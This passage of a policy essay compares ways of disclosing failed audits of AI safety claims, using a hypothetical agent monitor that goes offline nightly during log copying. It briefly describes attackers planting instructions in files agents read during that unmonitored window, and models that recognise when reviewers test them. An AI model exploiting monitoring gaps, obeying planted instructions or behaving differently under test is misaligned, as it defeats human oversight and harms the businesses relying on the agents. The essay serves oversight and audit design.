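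Here is what each reader would get if the failed claim concerned a monitor that stops for an hour every night.

| Reader | What the reader gets | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and the body that oversees reviewers; a regulator or court if the developer must take corrective action | The full report, including confidential material | When and why the monitor stops, with all the test results |
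| Experts settling a dispute | The parts that bear on the dispute | The test results that the developer contests |
| A business that uses the system | Findings about its own use | A bank learns that nothing monitored its agents during that hour |
| Standard-setters and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many reviews | Monitors often stop during maintenance |
| The public | What the review covered, the overall result and its limits | This version of the monitor failed to meet the 95% claim |

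The public would therefore hear of every failure. Other developers are not on the list, however, so they would learn the cause only from a trend report or a new standard, which could take much longer than a direct warning. The combined findings would also be hardly anonymous, because there are so few frontier developers.

A short public statement is useful only if readers know how thorough the review was. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting this. An audit card records who the reviewers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone checked their work. It also gives the reasons for these choices, the assumptions behind the tests and the limits of the conclusions.

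Most reports have left much of this out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside reviewers. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the reviewers tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the reviewers. None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date. These gaps are large, though the scale is crude and doesn't measure how good the reviews were.

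Most of what belongs on an audit card would not help an attacker. A developer with good reason to hide how its monitor failed could still let the reviewer state on a published card that the review lasted three weeks, that the reviewer couldn't see the logs and that the developer paid for the work.

### Registering a review before anyone knows the result

Medicine had a serious problem with unpublished unfavourable results. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 trials of antidepressants. The American drug regulator considered 38 of them positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as though they were positive.

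Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The entry names the main outcome the trial will measure. Readers can therefore see when results were never published or when the researchers reported a different outcome.

A reviewer and an AI developer could do the same. Before testing the monitor, they would publish the claim in the developer's exact words, the passing score, the reviewer's name, the end date and the redaction rules. Publishing these details would give attackers almost no useful information.

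Registration prevents a developer from quietly shelving a finished review, or from publishing only the best of several. Suppose a bad monitor has a 20% chance of passing any one review. If the developer commissions five separate reviews and publishes only a pass, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one pass. With a register, customers would see that the other four reviews had no published result. The developer also couldn't change the registered wording from "95%" to "most" halfway through a review without anyone noticing.

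A developer could still hire a consultant to test the monitor in secret and register a review only once it expected to pass. Registration may also lead the developer to avoid reviews entirely.

Registration doesn't guarantee publication either. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues looked at 4,209 registered clinical trials whose results were due under American law. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% in total. An AI register would need somebody to chase missing results, or a rule that the reviewer may publish once the end date has passed.

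### One failed review under five regimes

Suppose a developer sells coding agents and tells customers that its monitor catches 95% of the agents' harmful actions. A reviewer finds that this is true while the monitor is running, but that the monitor stops between midnight and one o'clock, when the company copies its logs. The agents do 16% of their work in that hour, so the monitor catches only 0.84 × 95%, or about 80%, of harmful actions. The developer could fix the fault in 30 days. Two rivals' monitors have the same fault, and the rivals don't know it. A criminal who knew about the fault could hide instructions in files that the agents will read just after midnight.

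**An immediate full report.** The reviewer publishes everything on the first day. Customers can pause their agents during the unmonitored hour, and both rivals can check their own monitors that afternoon. Criminals also learn about the hour, and can attack each of the three companies until it fixes the fault. The developer gets bad publicity whether or not it acts, so much of its incentive is to fix faults before the review, as in the fix-or-leave example. Its engineers may tell the next reviewer less, and if reviews are voluntary, the developer may not agree to another.

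With **an immediate, redacted summary**, the public learns that the monitor catches 80%, but not why. Customers know they can't rely on the 95%, but to be safe they would have to restrict their agents all day instead of for one hour. Rivals know that a monitor failed but not where to look, and criminals have to search for the gap. If the redaction has no end date, rivals may never learn the cause, even after the repair has made that cause harmless to the first developer.

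The reviewer could publish **after the fault is fixed or at a fixed deadline**, whichever comes first. If the deadline is 90 days, as it is for many software researchers, and the developer fixes the fault in 30, the full report appears then with a note that the fault is gone. This damages the developer much less than a report of an open fault would, so it has a good reason to hurry. Staff also know that the report will describe the repair alongside their mistake. British reviewers kept giving government projects bad ratings when the ratings were published months later, which is weak evidence that reviewers would stay candid. However, customers rely on a false figure for the month before publication. The reviewer also has to warn the two rivals privately before publishing, or the report will expose them while protecting the developer.

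**Publication only if the developer does not fix the fault.** This is the PCAOB's rule. If the developer repairs its monitor in time, nobody outside hears of the fault. This rewards repair more than any other regime does, because the developer avoids all publicity. It is also likely to make developers more willing to accept reviews. But a bank whose agent deleted files while the monitor was off never learns that it was off, and rival developers, who do not hear of the fault either, keep their own faulty monitors. Outsiders also cannot distinguish a developer that creates a new fault every year and repairs it in time from one that never had any.

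A long grace period lets the developer delay the fix. If it has twelve months, it can wait until day 360 to fix the flaw and still avoid publicity. If attackers have the invented 0.5% chance of finding a secret flaw each day, they would have an 84% chance of finding this one before it is fixed.

The reviewer could tell every developer that a monitor stopped during log copying, but give the verdict and the company's name only to a regulator. Both rivals could then repair their monitors within days, but customers would go on believing the 95% figure. The first developer's incentive would depend on what the regulator can do to it, and a fine of $1 million would add little. Staff would have less to fear from a report that leaves out the company's name, though rivals may guess it.

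| Regime | Incentive to fix | Candour | Learning by rivals | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate full report | Strong before the review, weaker afterwards | Most at risk | Fast and detailed | Greatest |
| Immediate summary with redactions | Similar, if the verdict stays in | Somewhat at risk | Fast but vague | Some |
| After repair or at a deadline | Strong, with a date attached | Moderate risk | Detailed but later | Little if the repair is on time and rivals get a warning |
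| Only if unrepaired | Strongest after the review, weak before it | Less at risk | None if the repair succeeds | Almost none if the repair succeeds |
| Anonymous lessons and a regulator | Depends on the regulator | Least at risk from publicity | Fast, if the lesson gives the cause | Little unless the warning leaks |

Nobody has tested these regimes against one another in AI, so the rankings are based on the example and on evidence from other industries. The weights would also depend on the fault. If no other developer could have the same fault, the industry loses little when a review is kept secret after a repair, except that other developers have less fear of being exposed next. Secrecy after a repair loses most of the review's value when every developer might have the fault, as with training that lets a grader see a model's reasoning.

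The strongest reason not to use the PCAOB's rule unchanged is that a developer may have made a false public claim. Audit firms rarely advertise a figure for the quality of their supervision, but the developer in the example used one to sell its product. Even if it repairs the monitor in time, it should have to tell customers that the old figure was wrong.

A reviewer can also release parts of one report at different times and to different readers. It could publish the verdict at once, send the cause of the failure privately to other developers, and release the test cases after the fault is fixed. This is more complex, since each part needs its own deadline and someone to enforce it.

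### Who decides that the fault is gone

Two of the five regimes depend directly on someone declaring the fault repaired. If the developer moves the log copying from midnight to three in the morning, a reviewer who repeats the original test will find the monitor running at midnight and pass it, although the gap has only moved. Kalkar and colleagues would have the reviewer state in advance what evidence would prove a repair, then retest the system and look for new faults the repair caused. Here, that means testing the monitor around the clock.

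The developer knows the system best but has an interest in saying the fault is fixed. The original reviewer knows the fault best and, if it works inside the company continuously, can test a repair the same week. During METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues point out that a reviewer who isn't there continuously may not learn until the next visit that the developer did nothing. The original reviewer may also want to be invited back, which gives it a reason to judge the repair generously.

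A second reviewer has less reason to protect the first reviewer's relationship with the developer. Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and the testing organisation SecureBio, so one of them could retest what another found, although Anthropic would still be choosing all three. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes to a panel of reviewers who took no part in the original work, and paying the panel from a common fund. They also propose barring reviewers from selling repair services to the companies they evaluate, because reviewers who had designed a repair would be judging their own work.

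A regulator could decide instead, as the PCAOB does. A regulator is more independent and can demand evidence, but it needs staff who understand the monitor. The PCAOB's standard of good-faith progress would also be too loose here, because a developer that had reduced the unmonitored hour to ten minutes would have made substantial progress but still left a criminal ten unmonitored minutes.

The judge's decision matters most when a repair cancels publication. Suppose a real repair costs $20 million, a cosmetic one costs $2 million, and publication would cost $30 million. A developer that thinks the judge will accept the cosmetic repair can save $18 million, and nobody else will ever see the report. With a fixed deadline, a lenient judge can still cause the report to be published too early, but customers and rival engineers can then read it and ask why the monitor stops at three in the morning.

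A model with certain faults, such as the ability to recognise when reviewers are testing it, can't pass any honest retest. A judge would have to decide whether the developer has repaired such a fault if it restricts the model, withdraws it or stops claiming that the tests prove it safe. Withdrawing the model removes the danger, but dropping the claim only makes the developer's statements more accurate, so the reviewer should still publish the weakness if the model stays in use.
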